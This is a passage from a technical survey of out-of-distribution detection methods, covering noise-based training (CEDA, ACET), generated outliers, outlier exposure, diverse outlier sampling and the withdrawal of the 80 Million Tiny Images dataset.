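Training on noise may also lower confidence on images that resemble it. House numbers in SVHN are often smooth and out of focus, with a few patches of colour, so they somewhat resemble blurred noise. Alternatively, the network may become confident only when an image contains the kind of detail found in the training images but not in noise. For a CIFAR-10 model, that detail might be fur, foliage or sharp outlines, which are also common in photographs of other objects.

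The second explanation fits the whole table better. Classrooms don't look much like blurred noise, but they do lack digits, and the SVHN model improves on them more than on CIFAR-10 images, with FPR95 falling from 0.324 to 0.084. Similarly, the MNIST model improves on clothing but hardly on letters, which are made of the same pen strokes as digits. Both mechanisms could well be at work, and training on the same noise without the blur would help separate them.

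Ruff and colleagues distinguish anomalies in low-level features, such as texture, from anomalies in meaning. A CIFAR-100 image differs from CIFAR-10 images only in meaning, since its edges, colours and textures are all similar to theirs. Noise contains no examples of unfamiliar objects with familiar textures. In terms of the optimal prediction derived earlier, a CIFAR-100 image is far from both the training data and the noise, so the objective doesn't determine the model's output.

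### Noise that the network memorized

Hendrycks and colleagues distorted images with noise and used them as training outliers, but the classifier "quickly memorized this statistical pattern" and detected new outliers no better than before. They also report that adding Gaussian noise to the training images doesn't teach a network to recognize new kinds of outliers when the task is complex. They give no figures for either result.

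This agrees with CEDA's results on photographs but conflicts with them on house numbers, where CEDA helped a lot. Hendrycks and colleagues include house numbers in their usual tests for CIFAR-10 models.

The difference in noise recipes probably explains most of the conflict. Adding noise to a photograph puts grain on top of it. A network's first layers can easily detect grain by comparing neighboring pixels, and the network can then lower its confidence whenever grain is present. This satisfies the training objective without changing the network's output on clean images. Blurred noise has no grain, so this shortcut doesn't work on it. CEDA's network may well have learned a different shortcut, such as lowering its confidence when sharp edges are absent, but that one happens to be more useful on house numbers.

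Geometry gives another reason to expect little from training on noisy images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value moves a CIFAR-10 image about $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$ in a random direction, so it typically moves the image only about 0.1 towards any other given photograph. Unrelated photographs are many times further apart than that. The noisy copies form another thin shell around each training image, and unfamiliar photographs lie outside it.

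In a problem with two or three inputs, noise around the training data covers the nearby input space much better. This is closer to the setting of noise contrastive priors, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2018 and which Hendrycks and colleagues cite in connection with their failed attempt. The method, mainly for regression, adds noise to training inputs and trains the model to give wide, uncertain predictions on the noisy inputs.

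The training schedules also differed. Hendrycks and colleagues usually trained a finished classifier with outliers for ten more epochs (passes through the data) at a low learning rate, while CEDA uses noise throughout 100 epochs. If their noise experiments followed the usual schedule, the network had less opportunity to change its features. Nobody seems to have tested both kinds of noise under one schedule, so we can only guess how much each cause contributed.

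### Noise before the real training

More recently, Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, trained a network on noise first and then on real data alone. The noise inputs were Gaussian and the same size as CIFAR-10 images. Each input got a random label, and the inputs and labels were redrawn at every step, so the network had no fixed examples to memorize.

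This sounds unlike a low-confidence loss but is nearly the same thing. If the label $Y$ of a noise image $z$ is equally likely to be any of the $K$ classes, the average cross-entropy is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_Y(z)\big] = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z) = \ell_{\text{unif}}(z).$$

On average, random labels therefore have the same effect as the uniform target, but they add some randomness to each gradient step. The novelty is in the timing of this training.

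Cheon and Paik argue that overconfidence begins before a network has seen any data. Networks with ordinary random starting weights already favored some classes and gave confident predictions on noise. The warm-up brought their confidence close to chance on both noise and real images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A network whose logits are nearly equal for every input would produce the same result, so low confidence at that stage doesn't show that the network can tell one kind of input from another.

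The warm-up on noise still had an effect after fully connected ReLU networks were trained on real images. The networks had two to six layers of 256 units, and their training sets were subsets of CIFAR-10 with 500 to 32,000 images. With the warm-up, confidence matched accuracy on test images more closely at every depth and dataset size. The improvement was greatest for deep networks with little data, where overconfidence is usually worst. Across ten networks, the warm-up also lowered confidence on SVHN and significantly raised AUROC ($P < 0.001$).

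*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study on April 9, 2026, according to *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2026), a press release from KAIST, the South Korean university where the work was done. KAIST expects the technique to be useful for initializing nearly all deep learning models.

The 2024 experiments don't support so broad a claim. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that their networks and tasks were small and that they ran no standard benchmarks. They compared their method with networks that had no warm-up, so it is unclear how it would fare against CEDA. The only outlier dataset in their detection test is SVHN, the one on which CEDA also did well. CIFAR-100, on which CEDA fails, would have been a more revealing test. A short warm-up may also matter less for a large convolutional network, because long training on plentiful data is more likely to erase its effect.

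### Outliers from a generative network

Training on noise may fail because noise is too unlike a photograph. In 2017, Lee and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to generate training images that were closer. In an ordinary GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator is trained to fool the discriminator, so its images become more like the training data.

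Lee and colleagues add a term that also rewards the generator for images on which the classifier's prediction is close to uniform. This goal conflicts with fooling the discriminator, because images that look like typical training data get confident predictions, while images that look nothing like it don't fool the discriminator. The generator therefore produces images near the edge of the training data, and the classifier is trained for low confidence on them. Training alternates between the two networks, so a better classifier leads to better outliers, which in turn improve the classifier.

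Hendrycks and colleagues tested this method with its published code, then continued training the same network on a large collection of real images. The table shows averages over their outlier test sets. Their false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution images that the filter rejects when it catches 95% of outliers, which swaps the roles of in-distribution images and outliers in FPR95.

| Trained on | Measure | Plain | GAN outliers | GAN outliers, then real images |
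|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | False alarm rate | 0.323 | 0.373 | 0.118 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 0.672 | 0.693 | 0.779 |
| CIFAR-100 | False alarm rate | 0.666 | 0.662 | 0.490 |

The GAN barely helped, raising AUROC by about 0.02 on both datasets and worsening the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues' test was harsher than the original because they used the code's default settings and a single network for all test sets, while Lee and colleagues had tuned a network for each. The settings could account for some of the shortfall.

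GANs of that period were also hard to train. Hendrycks and colleagues left out their larger images and text tasks because the GAN couldn't reliably generate text or images of that size.

### Outliers from diffusion models

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step, have largely solved the problem of image quality. With a text-conditioned model such as Stable Diffusion, the difficulty is choosing what to generate. For example, the prompt "a cat" produces images of cats, which are not useful as outliers for a cat classifier.

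Dream-OOD, a method from 2023 that also appears in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), solves this by using the training images and their class names to learn a feature space that the diffusion model can decode. It picks points in regions of that space where training images are rare, and the diffusion model turns them into pictures. Training on these pictures improved outlier detection.

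In *BOOD*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) take the training features closest to a boundary between classes, push them until they cross it, and decode the results with a diffusion model. On CIFAR-100, they report an average FPR95 of 0.107, compared with 0.403 for the best earlier method. The FPR95 of CEDA's CIFAR-100 model on other photographs remained above 0.8, but the two studies used different test sets and methods, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of using diffusion.

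Training on outliers this close to the boundary risks contradicting the labeled data. A feature that leaves the region for cats may enter the region for dogs, and if it goes far enough, it will decode to a picture of a dog, on which the classifier is then trained to give a uniform prediction. *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2024) makes a similar point about distance in general. Outliers too close to the training data can reduce accuracy on the original classes, and outliers too far away leave the classifier accepting too many out-of-distribution inputs. CEDA's results on photographs look like an example of the second problem.

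Other groups have looked for better ways to explore the space between these extremes. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also works with a diffusion model's embeddings, but builds on methods that learn non-linear relationships shared by the training data. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) generates outliers with a sampling method that simulates motion through a space, but still describes finding diverse and representative outliers as a key challenge. The number of outliers seems to be less of a concern, since *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* (2024) proposes training with very few generated images.

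Stable Diffusion's outliers have realistic fur, foliage and outlines because the model was trained on an enormous number of real photographs. Success with these outliers is therefore weak evidence that training on noise alone can lower a classifier's confidence on unfamiliar photographs. Papers in this area often present their methods as needing only in-distribution data, but this is true only of the data that the user has to collect.

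## What does adversarial search around the noise add?

After CEDA training, a CIFAR-10 network has about 10% confidence on noise images, but it usually still has nearly 100% confidence on some input close by. Hein and colleagues doubted that more noise would fix this. Covering the whole noise distribution might take too many samples, and research on adversarial examples (inputs with a small change chosen to mislead a classifier) had already shown that random variation in the training data doesn't make networks robust. ACET therefore searches around the noise for inputs that get high confidence and trains the network to have low confidence on them.

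### Why random samples miss the confident inputs

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reports that most networks keep their prediction when large random noise is added to an image, yet almost every correctly classified image has some tiny change that alters the prediction. The arithmetic of a single linear region shows how this puzzling contrast can arise.

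Suppose a ten-class network gives a uniform prediction, and one class's lead over each of the others has a slope of either 0.01 or −0.01 in each of the 3,072 pixel values. If every value moves by 0.3 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the lead typically changes by

$$0.3 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.17.$$

If every value instead moves in the direction that increases the lead, the effects add up to $0.3 \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 9.2$. The random change gives a confidence of about 0.12, while the chosen change gives 0.999. A random draw would pick the right direction for every value with probability $2^{-3072}$. Changes this large cross many linear regions, so the numbers for a real network will differ, but sampling is a poor way to find the worst case.

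### A maximum inside a minimum

ACET keeps CEDA's objective but replaces each noise image $z$ with the most confident input in the epsilon-ball around it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{out}}\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_{\max}(u)\Big].$$

The minimum is over the network's weights $\theta$, and the maximum is over inputs $u$ whose pixel values each differ from those of $z$ by at most $\epsilon$. The search can raise confidence in any class, since $\ell_{\max}$ is the log-confidence of the class with the highest confidence. The idea comes from adversarial training, which alters labeled images to increase the loss and then trains the network to classify them correctly.

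Hein and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.3$ on all four datasets. One training step works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labeled images and an equal number of blurred noise images, made by the CEDA recipe. Each noise image $z$ is a seed image, and its search starts at $u = z$.
2. Compute the gradient of the top log-confidence at $u$ with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every pixel value by 0.0075 in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. If any value is now more than 0.3 from the seed's, or outside the valid range, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
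4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has made 40 moves, and keep the most confident input found.
5. Hold that input fixed and update the weights once, to reduce its confidence and the cross-entropy on the labeled images.

Steps 2 to 4 are projected gradient descent (PGD), used here to maximize the objective instead of minimizing it. They require 40 passes forward and back through the network before each weight update, so ACET is much slower than CEDA.

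Step 5 can hold $u$ fixed because, at an exact maximum, the dependence of the most confident input on the weights has no first-order effect on the loss. The weakness is that 40 steps find only an approximate maximum. If the search misses a more confident input elsewhere in the ball, the update does not directly lower the classifier's confidence on it.

### Why the ball can be so large

Forty steps of 0.0075 add up to exactly 0.3. A pixel value therefore reaches the edge of the ball only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout, and a single reversal leaves it 0.015 short. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a corner of the ball, where every value has moved by the full 0.3, lies

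$$0.3 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 16.6$$

from the seed in Euclidean distance. That is slightly further than the 16.0 between a typical uniform noise image and plain mid-grey. (The limits on valid pixel values cut off some of the corners.) By comparison, a common test of CIFAR-10 classifiers changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031.

A change this large could easily make one photograph resemble another. If the search reached a recognizable dog, ACET would train the network to be unsure about dogs, contradicting the labeled data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this risk when the outliers overlap with the task's images, but argue that it is negligible for noise.

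A rough calculation for unblurred uniform noise supports them. For any given photograph, each noise value has at most a 0.6 probability of falling within 0.3 of the photograph's value at the same place, so the probability that all 3,072 do is at most $0.6^{3072} \approx 10^{-681}$. Blurring correlates neighbouring values, so the probability is higher for the noise that ACET uses, but the light and dark patches would still have to match the photograph's everywhere. The examples that Hein and colleagues print contain no visible digits or objects before or after the search.

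The same radius would be unsafe around other seeds. The ball around a plain mid-grey image, with every value at 0.5, contains every image whose values lie between 0.2 and 0.8. That includes any photograph once its contrast is reduced to 60%, and a person could easily recognize a dog in such a photograph. A photograph of fog or a blank wall would be nearly as bad a seed.

### Confidence on adversarial noise

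To test the networks, Hein and colleagues searched around new noise images with 200 steps instead of 40. These steps can cover a total distance of 1.5 per pixel value, five times the radius, which leaves room to change direction.

| Trained on | Confidence, plain | Confidence, CEDA | Confidence, ACET | AUROC, plain | AUROC, CEDA | AUROC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 | 0.031 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
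| SVHN | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 | 0.004 | 0.062 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.998 |

On the three colour datasets, the difference between CEDA and ACET is about as large as possible. CEDA's CIFAR-10 network perfectly separates plain noise from real images, but after the adversarial search, the noise almost always gets higher confidence than the real images.

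On CIFAR-100, Hein and colleagues observe that the search either reaches 100% confidence or achieves nothing, a split that the averages hide. The CIFAR-10 numbers fit the same pattern. If a share $s$ of the searches reached full confidence and the rest stayed at 0.1, CEDA's mean of 0.985 would imply $s = 0.983$, which is exactly its FPR95. By the same calculation, ACET's mean of 0.112 implies that about 1 search in 75 succeeded. The ACET network is thus still extremely confident about a few inputs near noise, rather than slightly too confident about all of them.

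This pattern also makes the results harder to interpret, because a failed search could mean either that the ball contains no confident input or that the network's output is flat around the seed, so the search has no gradient to follow. In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CEDA in particular looks much more robust than it is unless the attack also starts from points that worked against other networks. CEDA's small lead over ACET on MNIST may therefore be partly an artefact of the 2019 search. The test also used the same noise recipe and ball as ACET's training, so it provides little evidence about stronger attacks or balls of other shapes.

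### Other image sets

ACET's gains on unrelated images depend heavily on the task. The table shows what it adds to CEDA.

| Trained on | Outliers | AUROC, CEDA | AUROC, ACET | FPR95, CEDA | FPR95, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Classrooms | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.084 | 0.012 |
| SVHN | ImageNet photographs | 0.955 | 0.977 | 0.232 | 0.113 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.960 | 0.973 | 0.209 | 0.140 |
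| MNIST | Clothing | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| MNIST | Letters | 0.895 | 0.912 | 0.358 | 0.313 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.146 | 0.118 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.680 | 0.677 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.874 | 0.912 | 0.410 | 0.345 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 0.855 | 0.860 |

The house-number network improves most. At the FPR95 threshold, it accepts about 1% of classroom photographs, compared with 8% after CEDA. The CIFAR-10 network hardly changes. Its AUROC against CIFAR-100 is 0.852, slightly below the 0.856 from ordinary training, so neither noise nor the search around it helped there.

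A plausible reason is that the search finds simple features that are enough to make the network confident. If a faint stripe in the right place produces a confident "1", the search will add that stripe to the noise, and training will make the network stop relying on it. An SVHN network must then rely on more complete digit shapes, which images of classrooms rarely contain. A CIFAR-10 network must rely on richer textures and parts, but CIFAR-100 photographs contain those too. Hein and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

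Low confidence isn't always appropriate on these outliers. A handwritten "o" or "i" can look exactly like a 0 or a 1, so an AUROC of 1 on letters would be suspicious. Hein and colleagues therefore looked at the letters from "a" to "d" on which each MNIST network was most confident, and judged that these did resemble digits. Grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs don't resemble digits, yet the plain network's highest confidence on them was 99.6%, compared with 40.4% for the ACET network.

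### An unplanned effect on adversarial examples

ACET's search never alters real images during training, but Hein and colleagues found that ACET still lowered confidence on adversarial examples made from test images. They generated these examples with 80 PGD steps, using a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for the other datasets.

| Trained on | Confidence, plain | Confidence, ACET | AUROC, plain | AUROC, ACET | FPR95, ACET |
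|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.999 | 0.854 | 0.358 | 0.692 | 0.782 |
| SVHN | 1.000 | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0.778 | 0.279 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.034 | 0.512 | 0.590 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.863 | 0.010 | 0.267 | 0.975 |

Their explanation is that adversarial examples usually lie off the data manifold, the thin surface that realistic images occupy in the space of all possible images. An adversarial example would then be a kind of outlier despite being close to a real image. They call the result "to some extent unexpected" because ACET trains for low confidence only far from the training data.

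CEDA also trains on inputs that are off the manifold, but its CIFAR-10 network still had a mean confidence of 1.000 on adversarial examples, so being off the manifold can't be the whole explanation. Augustin and colleagues later argued that adversarial training on outliers stops spurious features from changing the network's confidence, and that this behaviour carries over to real images. That would explain why the search matters, since the search finds those features.

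The effect is still far too weak to serve as a defence. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of 0.512 is barely better than chance, and a threshold that accepts 95% of real images also accepts 59% of the adversarial examples. The mean confidence of 0.633 would result if the classifier had nearly full confidence on those 59% and close to uniform predictions on the other 41%, in which case a confidence threshold would clearly flag the 41% but miss the rest completely.

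The attack also aimed only for wrong labels and did not try to evade a confidence threshold. Some runs probably ended in a flat region of low confidence that a better search would have avoided. If an attack ignores the detector, even an undefended network can seem to detect it well with the right score. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested 14 ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 models at a radius of 8/255. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.023, but a score called embedding drift reached 0.888. An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the search.

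Augustin and colleagues tested a later version of ACET with a much stronger set of attacks. When these could change each pixel by up to 8/255, less than a third of the 2019 radius, the CIFAR-10 network classified only 12.7% of test images correctly. A network with ordinary training classified none correctly, so ACET adds some robustness, but too little to rely on.

Low confidence may also be the wrong goal for adversarially altered task images. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) object to treating these images as outliers because this causes unnecessary alarms. They want the detector to accept an image of a dog with slightly altered pixels, since it is still a dog. If a system can hand doubtful cases to a person, though, an alarm may still be better than a confident mistake.

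### Changes to the recipe

Photographs soon replaced noise as the seed images. Meinke and Hein took theirs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, and compared the resulting classifier with ACET trained around uniform noise. The table gives AUROC on unaltered outliers.

| Trained on | Outliers | Ordinary training | ACET, noise seeds | ACET, photograph seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
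| MNIST | Letters | 0.892 | 0.935 | 0.950 |
| SVHN | Classrooms | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.958 | 0.828 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.919 | 0.885 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.788 | 0.846 | 0.739 |

Starting the adversarial search from photographs works better in every row but the last. On CIFAR-10, though, ordinary training beats both versions of ACET, even though ACET uses 40 extra passes per update.

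The 0.828 on house numbers is especially odd because Hein and colleagues' noise-trained network had reached 0.981. Much of the difference probably comes from a lack of blur in the training noise. Meinke and Hein's noise-trained network had an AUROC of only 0.912 on blurred noise, which Hein and colleagues' network separated perfectly, so Meinke and Hein apparently didn't blur their training noise. If so, the gain on house numbers depended on the blur, and the adversarial search couldn't make up for leaving it out.

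In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues also used photographs as seeds, but reduced the radius to 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, keeping 0.3 only for MNIST. A corner of the CIFAR-10 ball is then 0.55 from its seed instead of 16.6. They chose these radii to match those of their own method, but small balls also suit photographs because the search has less room to turn an unrelated picture into a task image. A smaller radius can't fix seeds that are already task images, and the collection still contained objects from CIFAR-10's classes even after CIFAR's own pictures were removed.

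They also replaced the maximum form of the loss with the cross-entropy form, as Augustin and colleagues did, and report that this change and the photographs each improved ACET. The gain from the new loss fits the gradients derived earlier, since the maximum form barely corrects the highly confident inputs that a successful search finds.

The new loss also changes which inputs the search finds if the search maximizes it too. The search can then end on an input with 50% confidence instead of one with 90%, because the loss is high when one class has almost no probability. With three classes, the cross-entropy to uniform is 3.5 for the probabilities (0.5, 0.4999, 0.0001) but only 2.0 for (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Bitterwolf and colleagues avoid ending on the less confident input by returning the most confident one their search has visited.

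With these changes, ACET clearly beat ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.907 against CIFAR-100 and 0.966 against SVHN, compared with 0.843 and 0.877 for ordinary training. Training on the same photographs without any search did slightly better, at 0.924 and 0.976. The gain on unaltered outliers therefore comes from the photographs. Adding the search slightly reduces that gain but produces low confidence on altered outliers.

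A fixed step size can also weaken the search, because a step can jump over a narrow confident region or land where the network's output is flat and the gradient is zero. Meinke and Hein's training search halves the step whenever a move fails to increase the loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues used a fixed step during training, though their 40 steps could together cover nearly twice the radius. They used shrinking steps when attacking the trained networks.

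If the search is too weak, training can fail without an obvious sign in the loss, because the network appears to have low confidence at every point the search reaches. Augustin and colleagues found that 20 steps were often too few and that their CIFAR-10 network gradually became less robust, so they increased the number to 40 in stages. With a 50-layer network, training still repeatedly ended with confidence near 0.1 on real test images, which made the classifier's confidence useless, so they switched to 18 layers for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, neither size worked because the search kept failing to find the confident inputs, so they left ACET out of that comparison.

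*Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023), a more recent variation, searches for the worst case over whole distributions rather than pixels. It trains on synthesized outliers chosen for their "worst OOD regret". The regret for an outlier distribution is the network's outlier exposure loss minus the lowest loss that any network of the same kind could achieve on it, and the worst regret is the largest over all such distributions. The search therefore favours outliers on which the network can improve most, and it doesn't need to keep them within a fixed pixel distance of a seed.

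## Are real images better training outliers than noise?

Training on noise lowered a CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers but not on photographs of other objects, and ACET's search barely changed that. Outlier exposure (OE) instead trains on ordinary photographs of things outside the task, without a search. This lowers confidence on other objects and usually on noise, so the benefit carries over from photographs to noise much better than from noise to photographs. Whether it carries over to photographs unlike those in the outlier set is more contested.

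### The recipe and its results

Hendrycks and colleagues usually add the photographs only for the last ten epochs, after training a 40-layer residual network normally for 100 epochs. The learning rate for those ten epochs starts at 0.001 instead of 0.1, so the network changes fairly little. Using the photographs from the start works even better but takes more time and memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues took the outlier photographs for SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets from 80 Million Tiny Images. Its images are only 32 pixels wide, which is too coarse for Tiny ImageNet (200 object classes) and Places365 (365 scene classes). For those two, they used ImageNet-22K, a collection of photographs in about 22,000 classes.

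To help keep the test outliers new to the network, they removed CIFAR's own images from the first collection and the standard thousand-class subset of ImageNet from the second. They also chose $\lambda$ without using the test outliers, checking detection instead on noise and on damaged task images, such as pictures cut into 16 patches and shuffled.

One measure in these experiments is AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of rejected inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the filter rejects. AUPR is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Suppose a test has 100 outliers and 500 in-distribution images, and a threshold rejects 90 of the outliers and 30 of the in-distribution images. Precision is then $90/120 = 0.75$ at a recall of 0.9. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common outliers are. Hendrycks and colleagues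 use one outlier for every five in-distribution images, so random scores would give an AUPR of about 0.17.

The table shows averages over all test outliers. The false alarm rate is again the share of in-distribution images that the filter rejects when it catches 95% of outliers.

| Trained on | False alarms, plain | False alarms, OE | AUROC, plain | AUROC, OE | AUPR, plain | AUPR, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
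| SVHN | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.349 | 0.095 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 0.592 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.627 | 0.385 | 0.731 | 0.879 | 0.301 | 0.582 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.140 | 0.649 | 0.922 | 0.272 | 0.793 |
| Places365 | 0.635 | 0.282 | 0.665 | 0.906 | 0.331 | 0.710 |

The method also works on text. Training with Wikipedia sentences as outliers cut the false alarm rate from 0.424 to 0.049 for a classifier of newsgroup posts, from 0.435 to 0.008 for a classifier of questions, and from 0.749 to 0.273 for a classifier of film reviews. These rates are for a threshold that catches 90% of the test outliers.

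These averages mix easy and hard outliers. For the CIFAR networks, three of the eight test sets are synthetic: two kinds of noise, and blobs with sharp edges. The next table averages those three and lists the other five separately.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (three sets) | 0.261 | 0.006 | 0.504 | 0.138 |
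| SVHN | 0.288 | 0.048 | 0.693 | 0.429 |
| Textures | 0.428 | 0.122 | 0.715 | 0.544 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.475 | 0.173 | 0.704 | 0.498 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.387 | 0.121 | 0.740 | 0.575 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 0.435 | 0.280 | 0.649 | 0.621 |

On the five sets of real images alone, the CIFAR-100 network's false alarm rate falls from 0.700 to 0.533, a much smaller drop than in the overall average. The CIFAR-10 network does well throughout. Its AUROC against CIFAR-100 rises from 0.879 to 0.933, whereas with CEDA it was slightly lower than with ordinary training.

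The transfer may go only one way because a network can recognize noise by crude features, such as missing outlines, which don't help it recognize photographs of unfamiliar objects, since those have outlines too. To separate dogs from thousands of other things, the network needs features more specific to dogs, and noise also lacks those.

The Tiny ImageNet network looks like an exception because its AUROC on Gaussian noise was still only 0.765 after OE. It rose to 0.971 when Hendrycks and colleagues replaced confidence with the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. With 200 classes, a network can have the same confidence whether it gives one class a fairly high probability and spreads the rest evenly or divides nearly all the probability among a few classes. The second output is much further from uniform. OE had evidently changed the output on noise in a way that the largest probability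 didn't capture. The new score also lowered the average false alarm rate on this task from 0.140 to 0.075.

OE also brings a network's confidence closer to its accuracy. On a test set of half CIFAR-10 images and half outliers, the typical gap between the two was 0.194 for a plain network and 0.093 after OE. Both networks used a tuned temperature, and every prediction on an outlier counted as wrong.

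### What makes a good outlier set

The method needs far fewer than 80 million images. Hendrycks and colleagues' main experiments typically used about 1% of them, and limiting the set to 50,000 made a negligible difference.

The variety of the outliers seems to matter more. CIFAR-10 has tens of thousands of images but only ten classes, and using it as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved on ordinary training. In the reverse experiment, with CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average AUPR was 0.785 with ten outlier classes, 0.851 with thirty and 0.853 with fifty. Adding more classes after that barely helped.

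Ordinary training gave 0.592 and the web photographs 0.905, so the first ten classes already provided about 60% of the available gain. But the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effects of variety and dataset size, because CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and going from ten to thirty whole classes also triples the number of images.

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) tested how few outlier images are needed to train an anomaly detector, where the usual task is to recognize one normal class and reject everything else. It started with a single outlier image and added more, and found that surprisingly few were enough for competitive results. Outliers from a single class worked fairly well, though more variety helped. In one example it gives, finding defective screws among normal ones, random photographs probably won't help because they contain little information about what a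 damaged thread looks like.

This suggests choosing outliers close to the task, and Hendrycks and colleagues found some support for that. In their text experiments, detection improved significantly when they processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the classifier's own data. They suspect that the network could otherwise meet its training objective by using superficial differences between the two sources. But when they gave difficult outliers more weight, the network got better at detecting the hardest test outliers and slightly worse at detecting noise, so training apparently still benefits from easy outliers in ways it doesn't from hard ones.

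### A withdrawn collection and its replacement

The collection behind most of these results is no longer officially available. Its creators took it offline in the summer of 2020 because it labeled photographs with racist and misogynistic terms, according to Fox News' *MIT pulls massive AI dataset over racist, misogynistic content* (2020). Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) credits research by Abeba Birhane, then a PhD student in Dublin, with prompting the withdrawal. According to Gizmodo Australia, the creators said they would not restore the collection because it was too large, and its images too small, to check reliably by hand.

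OE doesn't use the dataset's labels, but the images were also a problem. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that they included pornographic photographs taken without consent, and that the dataset's creators asked researchers to delete their copies.

The code repository for *Outlier Exposure* offers a cleaned subset called 300K Random Images. It excludes images that belong to CIFAR classes, images that belong to the classes of two scene datasets (Places and LSUN), and images with divisive metadata. The first two exclusions also make tests fairer, since the scene datasets are common test outliers. If 50,000 images are nearly enough, the subset should work almost as well as the full dataset.

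In *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024) switched to the subset because of the withdrawal, and added a loss term intended to keep confidence on outliers a set margin below confidence on real images. *BackMix* (2025) still takes its training outliers from the original collection, with the CIFAR-10 images removed.

### Which outliers to train on

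A training run can use only some of a large outlier set, and random picks include many that the network already handles well. Several methods therefore select the outliers that the current network scores as most like in-distribution images. *DOS* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that this selection is too narrow. The paper sorted the 300K images into six clusters and found that this kind of selection took nearly twice as many from one cluster as from another.

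They also compared two outlier subsets of equal size, one drawn from a single cluster and the other spread evenly over all six. The evenly spread subset gave a much lower FPR95. This is better evidence for the benefit of variety than the experiment with CIFAR-100 classes, because the number of images stays fixed.

Their own method, diverse outlier sampling (DOS), combines the two aims. For each batch of candidates, it does the following:

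1. Compute the network's hidden features for every candidate and scale them to equal length, so that images with strong features don't dominate the grouping.
2. Group the candidates into clusters with similar features.
3. From each cluster, keep the outlier to which the network gives the lowest probability of rejection, and train on that one.

DOS uses a reject class instead of a uniform target, so it is best compared with NTOM, an earlier method that also has a reject class but picks outliers only by difficulty. On CIFAR-100 with the 300K images, the average FPR95 over six test sets was 0.502 for NTOM, 0.244 for DOS, 0.471 for plain OE with randomly chosen outliers, and 0.830 for ordinary training. Choosing only the hardest outliers was no better than choosing at random with OE, though NTOM and OE also use different losses.

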